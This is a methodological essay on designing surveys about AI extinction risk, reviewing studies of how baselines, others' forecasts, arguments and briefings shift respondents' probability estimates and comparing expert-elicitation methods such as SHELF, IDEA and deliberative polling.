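On one question, the baseline shown to respondents turned out to be too low. In 2025, the panel forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The baseline was 2%, from an early version of a working paper, and the median expert forecast 18%. A later version of the paper put the share for November 2024 at between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%.

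The experts' answers with the better figure would have depended on how they used the first one. Those who expected use to grow ninefold would have answered 37%. Those who expected it to rise by 16 percentage points would have answered 20%, and those who pictured a typical office in 2030 without thinking much about the baseline would still have answered 18%. The published summary describes the forecast as more than a fourfold increase, which compares the experts' answer with a baseline they never saw. A note gives the original figure, but someone who read only the headline result would think the experts expected about half as much growth as they did.

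The baseline clearly didn't determine the answers. A quarter of the experts gave 9% or less and a quarter gave 30% or more, while the public's median was 10%. The experts also didn't multiply every baseline by the same factor. They expected AI's share of US electricity to rise about sevenfold by 2030, daily use of AI for companionship to rise 2.5-fold, and private investment in AI to double. Still, the 2% baseline could have lowered everyone's forecast of work hours. Repeating the question with the old baseline for a random half of the panel and the new one for the other half would measure any such effect. Giving the range of 1.6% to 6.6% would also have shown respondents that the current level was uncertain.

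An experiment in Germany tested the effect of a briefing that contains something very close to the correct answer. *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues, 2026) reports on surveys from 2020 in which people predicted the results of another survey. That survey had asked German adults whether public spending on schools should increase, and 77% of those given no further information said yes. The researchers randomly divided the ordinary respondents who made predictions into four groups, and also asked 127 economics professors for their predictions.

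| Group | Extra information or incentive | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary respondents | None | 47% |
| Ordinary respondents | Answered the school spending question themselves first | 48% |
| Ordinary respondents | Offered €1 for an accurate prediction | 50% |
| Ordinary respondents | Told that 78% had said yes in 2019 | 53% |
| Economics professors | None | 65% |

The 2019 figure was by far the best clue available, since it came from a similar survey in the same country only a year earlier. A respondent who took it seriously should have predicted something near 78%. The group's average prediction rose only from 47% to 53%, about a fifth of the way there. Most people may have moved a little, or one in five may have copied the figure while the rest ignored it, which would produce the same average. Survey designers should not assume that people will use a relevant number when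 given one.

Grewenig and colleagues call this figure an anchor, but it was also good evidence. No group was shown "78%" as an unrelated statistic, such as the share of Germans who own a bicycle, so the experiment can't show how much of the six-point rise came from the number's relevance. The predictions became more accurate because the number was accurate. If a badly run survey in 2019 had found 20%, the same influence would probably have made them less accurate.

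The professors did better than any of the ordinary groups even though they had no extra figure, and the education specialists among them did no better than the rest. Reasoning seems to matter more than access to facts. Ordinary respondents who said they worked the answer out or drew on knowledge predicted 57% on average, compared with 44% for those who relied on gut feeling. People who said they had searched online or knew of related studies were, if anything, less accurate. These comparisons are between different kinds of people, so they don't prove that making someone reason more carefully would close the gap. The offer of €1 is a fairer test of extra effort, and it raised the average by only three points.

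The survey these people were trying to predict included its own briefing experiment. On average, Germans guessed that the state spent about €4,700 a year on each pupil, when it spent €7,300. Support for higher spending was 59% among respondents who first learned the true figure, 18 points lower than among those who received no information. A third group could click to see the figure, but only 23% did, and support in that group was 72%. So a statistic can have a large effect when it corrects a mistaken belief, but few people will see it if they have to click first.

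A question about extinction has no current level that background information could report. The closest substitutes are reference events and the records of earlier technologies, but a respondent can use these as evidence only if she thinks AI resembles them.

### Other people's forecasts

Someone else's forecast is evidence if that person knows something the respondent doesn't. Because it is also a number printed next to the answer box, it can anchor even a respondent who has no reason to trust it.

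Participants in the 2022 Persuasion Tournament received background information on each risk, including earlier expert estimates where these existed. This makes sense in a tournament that aims for the best possible forecasts, because participants don't each have to find the same material. But the final answers don't show what participants would have said without those estimates. Later surveys that quote the tournament's medians to respondents may also pass on some of the influence of those older estimates, and two surveys can then agree partly because one influenced the other.

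*Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market Reveals Lack of Anchoring* (Olson, Twardy and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people should commit to their own estimates before they see what others think. Participants in a prediction market bet on events, and the current price serves as the group's probability. The study used the DAGGRE market, which received funding from the US intelligence community and let users change that probability directly. The researchers randomly assigned half of those who registered to enter their own lowest, highest and best estimates for an event before they could see the market's probability. The other half could see the market's history straight away.

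Once the first group saw the market, they moved closer to it. Their first changes to the market's probability differed significantly from the best estimates they had just entered, but not from the other group's first changes. Olson and colleagues had expected people to hold on to their own estimates. They concluded from the similarity between the groups that users of the ordinary market were not suffering from an anchoring bias.

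The experiment suggests that writing down an estimate first does little to keep people from being influenced by a number they see afterwards. Both groups had seen the market, so their similarity can't show that it had no influence, and the shift within the first group suggests that it had a good deal.

Olson and colleagues chose the word "bias" because following the market did no detectable harm. They measured error with the Brier score, on which lower is better. The first group averaged 0.74 for their own best estimates and 0.60 for their revisions after seeing the market, while the other group's revisions averaged 0.71. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they give no sign that the market misled people. A market's probability contains information from many participants, so moving towards it is often sensible. The median of an earlier extinction survey deserves less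 trust, because nobody has been able to check whether such medians are accurate.

The new procedure also reduced participation. Of the 1,275 people assigned to it, 412 gave at least one estimate on a question whose answer was later known, but only 80 went on to change the market, compared with 145 in the other half. Some people may have felt they had already given their opinion, and the extra work may have put others off. For a survey, though, the first estimate is valuable because it records what the respondent thought before she saw anyone else's number, which no later question can recover.

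### Arguments, from five headlines to four months of debate

Researchers have exposed people to arguments about AI risk for anywhere from a minute or two to several months, and the longest exposure did not produce the largest change.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening sentences in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read five items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none.

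The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The average would rise by a quarter of a point if one reader in four chose the next answer up and the rest didn't change theirs. The June experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the rise was 0.31 points, a smaller share of the scale. The rise on that scale was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the large number of effects they were testing.

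None of this can be converted into a probability. The capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, so a reader could become more convinced that AI is capable of a harm without thinking that it will happen. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi recognised that the question might mix likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions about each.

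There is also a hint of a salience effect in the February experiment. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, although a story about AI escaping human control has very little bearing on whether a hiring program discriminates. This could be explained by a general feeling that AI is dangerous, or by a reasonable inference that AI is more powerful than the reader had thought. In June the rise was only 0.12 points and could have been due to chance, so the evidence for either explanation is weak. Any survey that tests a briefing could still include a question about something unrelated to the briefing as an easy check for such effects.

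Campaigners often want to know instead what makes people care. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. They may be right, but greater concern doesn't imply a higher probability estimate. A person can become much more worried about losing her job to AI and still put the chance of extinction at 2%.

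Experts' views seem harder to change with a short text. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Each was randomly assigned one of four readings that took less than five minutes. Three warned about dangerous technology: an explanation of the problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay by Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

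Their views shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The *WIRED* article made this comparison better designed than most, because it separated the effect of reading a warning from the effect of reading about AI at all. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. People may also repeat their answers to stay consistent when they see the same nine questions a few minutes later.

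Field suggests that experts' scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with it. Experts who knew less about concepts such as instrumental convergence (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation) were also less concerned. But people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it, and some of the most knowledgeable participants were safety researchers who had chosen the field. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, reading a clear account by a leading researcher should probably have some effect on sceptics. Five minutes of reading may be too little, but so far the experiment does not support this explanation.

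The AI Impacts survey also includes a summary of an argument by Russell. Grace and colleagues told some respondents that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want, then asked how important the problem was. In October 2023, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. Because the summary was part of the question, the survey can't show how many would have said so without it.

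A longer event, with a very different audience, had a clearer effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same extinction question before and after the event. The question used AI Impacts' general wording, with an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

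The reported median rose from 50% to 70%, but this may overstate the change, because respondents chose from seven ranges and these figures are the midpoints of the ranges that contained the median. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 didn't change. The size of the shift depended on how much people said they had already known about the topic.

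| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One would expect this pattern if the arguments worked as evidence, because someone who has read the book has already taken its arguments into account. But people who know little about a subject also rely more on whatever cues they have just received, so salience would produce a similar pattern. Participants reported their prior familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion could have changed how much they felt they had known. And just two people account for the fall among the experts.

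The study had no control group, and its audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, the mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers who answered the general wording in 2023. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just listened to a speaker warn of extinction may have felt some pressure to raise their answers, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the remaining answers would exaggerate the effect. The organisers could have randomly chosen half the audience to answer only before the event and the other half only after, which would have provided a proper control group but wouldn't have removed the social pressure.

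The ranges also make it hard to say how the event would have affected a more sceptical audience. If we treat the means as one person's answers, her probability rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it, which multiplies her odds by a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. The same evidence would move someone from 2% to about 2.6%. Both answers fall in the lowest range, "under 5%", so the survey would have recorded no change.

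Confidence also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. They are probably right, but a persuasive speaker can make people more confident in a conclusion whether or not the evidence supports it.

The Persuasion Tournament went much further than any of these studies, giving its 169 forecasters incentives to share their best arguments over four months. In *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) report that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views, and they describe this failure to converge as the tournament's most puzzling scientific question.

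To move from the superforecasters' median of 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%, a person would need evidence about eight times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't. Two independent pieces of evidence as strong as the one in the vision researcher's example would be enough. The superforecasters evidently didn't think they had received even that much.

They may have already known the main arguments, in which case months of repetition gave them no new evidence. They may also have discounted what they heard because they knew their opponents had a reason to pick the most persuasive points. Neither side could have persuaded the other by pointing to a better forecasting record, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025.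 Accuracy over three years is weak evidence about who is right on extinction, so their similar records give each side only a weak reason to move towards the other's view.

The Harvard newcomers and the tournament's forecasters are probably near opposite ends of the range in how much a briefing changes people's answers. The same argument could raise the average by ten points among interested beginners and leave the average among forecasters unchanged. A briefing's effect in one population is therefore a poor guide to its effect in another, and a survey that compares briefed experts with a briefed public may partly measure how new the briefing was to each group.

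### Examples

Examples used to illustrate a term can influence answers by bringing some cases to mind and leaving out others. One question in the AI Impacts survey is how much society should prioritise AI safety research, defined as research aimed mainly at reducing AI's potential risks. Earlier versions of the question gave four examples. In October 2023, a random half of respondents saw a fifth, about bias in AI systems. Grace and colleagues report that adding it did not affect the results, so they combined the two versions. Overall, 70% wanted society to give this research higher priority.

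This comparison is close to a pure test of salience, because AI researchers already know that AI systems can be biased and the example told them nothing new. The result suggests that small changes to a list don't affect answers much. Roughly 665 people answered each version of the question (1,329 in total), so a difference of seven percentage points would probably have shown up, but one of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

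The result doesn't generalize very far, though. A fifth example adds less than a first, and this one could have had opposite effects on different people. Someone who cares about discrimination might have supported safety research more after seeing it, while someone mainly worried about extinction might have thought the money would go to the wrong problem. The question was also about priorities, on which most AI researchers probably already have an opinion, whereas few have already settled on a probability of extinction.

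## Deciding whether to brief respondents before asking for a number

A designer has to decide whether to include a briefing without knowing how far it will move the answers. A vision researcher might misunderstand the extinction question, for instance by taking "disempowerment" to mean losing her job. She would then be answering a different question, and her number would be useless whatever the survey's purpose. Or she might understand the question but never have heard an argument for or against the risk. Her number would then be an accurate record of an uninformed opinion, which is a fault only if the survey is meant to improve people's judgement.

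### The case against briefing

In October 2023, AI Impacts sent a survey to around 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 responded. If the respondents had first read two pages about AI risk, their answers could no longer have represented the views of the other 17,000, who had not read them. A minister who wanted to know how AI researchers would react to a new safety rule would be better off with the unbriefed answers, even if they were poorly informed.

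The content of the two pages also depends on who writes them. A designer who thinks that loss of control is the main danger will explain how it could happen, and one who expects AI progress to stall will include the evidence for that. Both can be honest and still may not notice what they have left out. Their choices also affect whether sceptics will believe the result. AI Impacts already has to answer the suspicion that it designs its survey to please its funders, and that would be much harder if it had shown respondents reasons to worry just before the extinction question.

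Respondents may also treat a briefing as a hint about the answer the researchers want. AI Impacts pays its respondents $50. If a survey paying that much opened with an account of how AI might kill everyone, some people would probably feel awkward about typing 0%. Kestin and Soares worried about something similar with their Harvard audience, although the poll there was anonymous and nobody was paid.

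A briefing can also cause respondents to drop out. In Field's survey of AI experts, 24 of the 111 participants (22%) left before the questions that followed the reading. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which had no reading passage, about 5% of those who answered any questions did not finish. The surveys differed in other ways, so the reading may not explain the whole difference. But people who stop at a page about AI catastrophe are unlikely to be a random sample of respondents. If a briefing changes nobody's mind in a group that would average 10%, but a fifth of the group leaves, all of whom would have answered 1%, the average among those who remain is 12.25% ((10 − 0.2 × 1) / 0.8), and the briefing appears to have raised it.

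A survey can influence respondents' answers even without a briefing. The AI Impacts extinction question comes at the end, after several minutes of other questions about AI. "Unbriefed" therefore means only that the researchers gave respondents no information beyond the questionnaire.

### The case for briefing

Without guidance, even experts imagine different events. Field asked participants to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans, and another the belief that catastrophe is impossible. A third thought the pressing danger was companies using AI unethically. A fourth pointed to slow harms that accumulate, such as fake news, growing inequality and autonomous weapons that make military confrontation more likely.

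Designers can find many misunderstandings before the survey starts. AI Impacts asks test respondents to take the survey while saying aloud what they think each question means and how they are working out an answer. If several of them explain "disempowerment" differently, the designer can rewrite the question instead of adding a page of background.

Better wording can't supply arguments that respondents have never considered, or data they have never seen. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of catastrophic misuse and loss of control. They write that experts struggle to give informed judgements without prior data to calibrate on. The participants also thought that meaningful estimates require knowing both a field such as cybersecurity and enough about AI, and that few people know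 both. A vision researcher's knowledge of image recognition, for example, doesn't show her how hard it is to make a pathogen or how governments would respond to an outbreak.

Jackson and colleagues have in mind estimates used to calculate risk, where an uninformed number does real damage. In an opinion survey, however, a finding that most of a profession has never thought about the question would be worth publishing.

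### Does knowing more about AI safety make people more concerned?

If learning the main ideas of AI safety usually changed people's estimates greatly, a survey of unbriefed researchers would mostly reflect their unfamiliarity with those ideas. Field's 2025 survey is the most detailed evidence on how much AI experts know about them. He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also wrote to around 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a fellowship programme in Cambridge. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship.

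Participants rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety:

- the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests
- scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people
- instrumental convergence
- coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed

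| Concept | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Of the experts, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and some of the rest had heard the term but knew no more than that. The 21% given in the paper's abstract as the share who "had heard of" it is therefore too low.

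Respondents can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. 51% of participants agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Only about 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, so at least one in eight accepted something close to the idea while barely knowing the term. Experts also have gaps in their ordinary technical vocabulary. Around 40% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning textbooks.

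People who knew the safety concepts better were somewhat more concerned. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with agreement that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Some differences look larger. For example, 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

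This link doesn't show that learning the concepts raises concern. Worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, and enjoying speculation about the distant future could make someone both more likely to do that reading and more willing to believe in disasters.

How Field recruited participants could also have produced much of the link. Asked on a scale from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, the safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Suppose the safety researchers also rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else. With a plausible spread of answers (a standard deviation of 1.3 points for familiarity), this small group alone would create a correlation of about −0.18, even if familiarity made no difference among the other participants. Recalculating the correlation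 without the safety researchers would be an easy check.

Presenting the concepts to randomly chosen people would provide stronger evidence. Field did something like this with short readings, which had no clear effect. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between their Harvard audience's familiarity with the arguments and its estimates before the event, but sceptics who knew the arguments well may not have attended.

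AI Impacts' comparison of its respondents also suggests that prior knowledge matters little. In 2023, respondents who had thought little about the subject had the same 5% median as the whole sample, and those who had thought a lot about it gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

These findings are compatible with Field's. A correlation as weak as his could easily leave the median unchanged when so many people round their answers to 5% or 10%. Field also measured agreement with statements rather than probabilities, and knowing technical terms is different from having thought about social impacts. Together, the two surveys give little reason to think that AI researchers' unbriefed answers are low merely because most of them haven't studied the subject.

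But they don't show what a briefing would do. A respondent who had answered 5% might say 0.1% or 30% after a day reviewing the evidence, and if equal numbers of people moved each way, the median could stay the same.

### How formal expert elicitation handles background information

Organisations that depend on expert estimates often give their experts background information. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), for example, assesses risks in food and animal feed for the European Union, often with too little data. Its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) warns that experts' unaided judgements of the quantities EFSA needs are often biased, and sets out three procedures for improving them, all of which involve preparation that would be impossible in a 15-minute survey.

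One version of SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, brings four to eight experts together with a trained facilitator. Beforehand, the organisers collect the most relevant evidence in a dossier, and the experts read a draft and add anything they think is missing. The University of Sheffield's *Evidence dossier template*, designed for workshops on medical treatments, includes a question for the experts about whether the dossier omits any key studies. It also limits the summary of each trial to five bullet points.

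O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a workshop he ran in July 2014 for a project commissioned by the UK Department of Health. Five experts estimated how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. They spent the morning learning to make probability judgements, practising on another question and going through the dossier. They didn't start on the real question until 14:15.

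Each expert then privately wrote down the lowest and highest values they found plausible, followed by a middle value and the quartiles around it. The group saw everyone's figures only after this, and then discussed the differences, referring to the dossier where they could. In SHELF, the experts finish by agreeing on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

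The dossier is meant to counter experts' tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind first, which is often recent research or their own. If everyone has just reviewed the same studies, their estimates are less likely to be affected by someone forgetting one.

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend a different order in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and its developers first designed it to help the Australian government make biosecurity decisions. Experts clarify what the questions mean and make private estimates. They then compare their answers with the other experts', discuss the evidence and make a second private estimate. The organisers combine these second estimates mathematically. For the probability of a single event, each expert gives the lowest plausible figure, then the highest,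 and finally a best guess.

Hemming and colleagues advise giving experts background information after the first round, because they may anchor on it, including on irrelevant numbers. A classroom experiment by O'Hagan supports this worry. He asked people on his courses for the probability that there were more than 2 million Muslims in England and Wales in 2011, and the probability that there were more than 8 million. About 90 people answered in each order. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher average probabilities for both, although the question contained no information about the true number.

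SHELF presents the evidence before the first estimate so that experts don't overlook it, while IDEA holds it back so that they don't anchor on it. Nobody knows which works better. O'Hagan says a proper test would need large numbers of real experts, randomly assigned to different procedures, on many questions whose answers later become known. For a survey about extinction, the IDEA order has an extra advantage because it records what people thought before the organisers gave them anything to read.

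Discussion also reveals misunderstandings that careful preparation misses. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, report that the second round of a remote exercise improved the estimates and helped to remove ambiguity from the language. Survey respondents who never talk to each other can't clear up ambiguities this way.

EFSA's experience with another of its procedures, Delphi, suggests that respondents may not read or understand an online briefing. Delphi participants usually don't meet. They answer in rounds and see anonymous summaries of each other's judgements. When EFSA first tried a version that asked for probabilities, the experts received detailed instructions by email. O'Hagan writes that their answers made it clear they had either not read the instructions or not fully understood them. These experts had agreed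 to take part in a serious exercise, and a researcher filling in a questionnaire between meetings is unlikely to read more carefully. If a survey includes a briefing, one or two questions about its contents will show how many respondents read and understood it.

EFSA's remaining procedure, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, has experts answer questions to which the organisers already know the answers. This gives the experts practice and also tests them, and those who do well get more weight in the final result. A survey could use similar questions as practice, but good answers wouldn't show that someone could judge the risk of extinction.

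The main difficulty in borrowing these methods is the dossier. O'Hagan's experts could look at evidence about illness among people of the same age. A dossier on human extinction would have no past cases and would consist largely of arguments and other people's forecasts, so the author's choice of what to include would matter much more. Even for ordinary subjects, EFSA treats writing a dossier as a skill that people have to learn. Sahlin et al. (2024), in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, list 12 courses held for EFSA, two of which taught it. Survey designers could easily copy the draft review by having two or three people who are worried about AI and two or three who are not each read the briefing before the survey opens and say what is missing.

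### Deliberative polling

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988, goes further by making briefing its whole purpose. Researchers first poll a random sample of the public, then invite them to a meeting, often over a weekend. Participants receive briefing materials that people from opposing sides have checked, discuss them in small groups with a moderator, and question a panel of experts. At the end, they answer the original questions again.

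Fishkin's method is meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider the issue properly, rather than what it thinks now. The objection that briefed respondents no longer represent the unbriefed public therefore doesn't apply to his method.

It is harder to verify that the method measures informed public opinion, because nobody can observe the whole public after a weekend of study and compare it with the sample. Another committee might have approved different materials, and participants would then have formed somewhat different opinions. Participants in the same small group also influence each other, so 200 people in 15 groups provide less evidence than 200 people who never met. Finally, organizers mostly ask participants which policies they support. A weekend of study may well help someone decide whether she wants stricter rules for AI companies without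 helping her distinguish a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.01% chance.

The Harvard event was closer to a deliberative poll than most briefings are, since Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. But the audience members had chosen to attend, and only one invited speaker made a case. A true deliberative poll on extinction would start with a random sample and have a sceptic on the panel. The researchers would need to describe the result as something like "people who spent a weekend studying the question gave a median of 4%", not "the public gives a 4% chance", because they wouldn't have measured what the general public thinks.

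### Definitions, and balanced arguments

Researchers can brief respondents without asking for a weekend of study. The most limited briefing explains only what the question means. Academics who want forecasts of a study's results already do this, and the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Forecasting Survey Guide* shows how to fit it into 10 to 15 minutes. Respondents read one or two pages about the study, then learn exactly how the researchers will measure the outcome, and then make their prediction. Non-experts may need more, such as an explanation of random assignment. The guide also recommends a link that keeps the description open in another window, because forecasters often want to look at it again.

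For an extinction question, the equivalent text would be much shorter. It would define the outcome, the cause and the time limit, but wouldn't explain how the event might happen, since that explanation would partly argue that it could. Even a plain definition can suggest a view of the future. Field defined artificial general intelligence as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. This gives everyone a concrete standard, but a participant who had never imagined such a machine might take the definition as a sign that researchers expect one.

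A survey can also present arguments on both sides, in random order. If half the sample reads the case for worry first and the other half reads the case against it first, neither case gets an overall advantage from its position, and the researchers can measure how much the order matters. For example, averages of 8% and 12% for the two orders would show that order alone shifted the answers by four percentage points, which is a good reason not to treat the final figure as precise.

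Randomising the order doesn't correct for the choice of arguments, or for one case being longer or better written than the other. To reduce the designer's influence, each side can write its own text to a fixed length. Alternatively, the survey can include the points that people working in AI raise most often. Field chose the nine statements in his survey roughly this way. He took 42 interviews in which AI experts had responded to arguments for existential risk, used the language model Claude to extract their main objections, and kept the nine most prominent. This leaves the designer less freedom, though a common objection isn't necessarily a good one.

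Surveys should also ask respondents what they thought of the texts. After Field's readings, participants rated how plausible and convincing they found the argument, and some wrote comments. One complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". If a briefing doesn't change the answers, ratings like these help show whether respondents found it unconvincing or already knew what it said.

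### Asking before and after

A survey can measure a briefing's effect by asking respondents for a probability, showing them the briefing, and asking again. Because this compares each person's two answers, even a small sample can reveal a shift, but the first question may affect the second answer.

Suppose the vision researcher types 2%, reads a persuasive article, and sees the same question ten minutes later. If she hadn't answered before, she would now say 6%. But she remembers her 2%, and changing it to 6% would mean admitting that a single article had tripled her estimate, so she writes 3%. Another respondent might infer from being asked twice that the researchers expect people to change their minds, and raise his answer more than the article warrants. The first question may also change how people read the article, because someone who has just committed to a number will probably look for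 whatever supports it.

A group that answers only after the briefing has no earlier number to defend or revise. If the researchers choose this group at random, its answers before the briefing would have been about the same as everyone else's. The table shows three made-up results in which everyone reads the same briefing.

| Asked twice: before | Asked twice: after | Asked only after | Likely effect of having answered before |
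|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 16% | People stayed close to their first number |
| 10% | 16% | 12% | People made a show of revising |
| 10% | 14% | 14% | None, or two effects that cancel out |

In the first row, an ordinary before-and-after study would show that the briefing raised estimates by two points, when it raised them by six among people who hadn't already given an estimate. In the second row, it would show a rise of six points when the true figure was two.

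The group that answers twice gives its first number before reading anything, so it also provides the unbriefed answers. Two groups are therefore enough to measure the effects of the briefing (by comparing the first column with the third) and of asking twice (by comparing the second with the third). But both groups read the briefing, so if people raise their answers to please its authors, both post-briefing averages will be too high. The design also needs many more participants than a simple before-and-after study because it compares different people, whose estimates of extinction risk vary enormously.

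At the Harvard event, 24 people answered only the second survey. Their answers can't serve as this kind of check because these people weren't randomly assigned to skip the first survey. Some may have arrived late, and others may have become interested in the poll only after hearing Soares.

IDEA also asks for two estimates, so an expert's second number may stay too close to her first. Private answers reduce the problem because nobody else has to know she changed her mind. A survey can reduce it further by announcing at the start that the question will appear twice and saying that keeping an answer is as useful as changing it.

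### Briefing a random half

If the researchers brief a random half of the sample and ask everyone once, nobody will feel bound by an earlier answer. The unbriefed half shows the population's current opinion, and the difference between the halves shows the effect of the briefing. AI Impacts could do this easily, because its software already sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. With 2,778 respondents, briefing even a quarter of them would mean briefing nearly 700 people.

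The published report should give both figures, not their average, along with the full text of the briefing. If the unbriefed half says 5% and the briefed half says 9%, an average of 7% describes neither the field's current view nor its view after reading the briefing.

The briefed and unbriefed halves of the sample remain comparable only if about the same share of each finishes the survey. To protect against uneven dropout, the designer can ask a few questions about background and prior knowledge before the briefing, and use the answers to see what kind of people dropped out. Giving the unbriefed half an equally long article on another topic would also help, because both halves would then lose the people who dislike reading.

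### Choosing by aim and prior knowledge

Before deciding on a briefing, the designer should have about a dozen people from the target population talk through the extinction question. If they describe different events, the question needs better wording or a definition, whatever the survey is for. If they understand the question but have little to say about the risk, whether to brief respondents depends on the survey's aim.

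| Aim | Respondents know little about AI risk | Respondents know the main arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Record current opinion | Definitions only, with a "don't know" option | Definitions only |
| Get the best possible judgement | Training and practice, a private first estimate, then a dossier, discussion and a second estimate | The same, with less training and a dossier limited to evidence they may have missed |
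| Learn what people would think if they were informed | Balanced materials and discussion for a random sample, with some people asked only afterwards | A briefing will probably add little |
| Measure what a particular briefing does | Brief a random half | Brief a random half of a larger sample, since any shift will probably be small |

Prior knowledge must mean knowledge of the risk. Most AI researchers belong in the left-hand column on Field's figures, despite their expertise, and so do many specialists in pandemics or nuclear weapons. If a sample includes both informed and less informed respondents, the designer should plan for the less informed and report each group's results separately.

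A government department might want to know both what AI researchers think now and what they would say after looking at the evidence. It could run a large unbriefed survey and then invite 20 or 30 of the respondents, chosen at random, to an exercise like IDEA. The department could check whether those who accepted were typical by comparing their original answers with everyone else's.

A designer who has only 15 minutes of each person's time, and too few respondents to split into briefed and unbriefed groups, should leave out the briefing. After the extinction question, the survey can ask how much respondents had thought about the subject before. Readers who suspect that the answers reflect ignorance can look separately at those who had thought about it more. If everyone received a briefing, readers couldn't estimate its effect on the answers.

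## Writing the invitation and ordering the questions

Respondents get information from a survey even when it includes no briefing. The vision researcher sees its title and the names of the people running it before she opens it. She then learns from the early questions what those people consider worth asking, and she may infer from the extinction question that somebody takes extinction seriously.

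A title or sponsor that reveals the subject mainly affects who takes part. The Harvard audience had come to hear about the dangers of AI, and before the talk began, 57% of those Kestin and Soares surveyed put the risk at 40% or more. Earlier questions can change the answers of people who have already agreed to take part.

### What an earlier question does to a later one

The standard findings on question order come from Schuman and Presser (2006), who present data from more than 200 experiments in 34 surveys in *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980*. They concluded in 1981 that order effects are neither pervasive nor rare.

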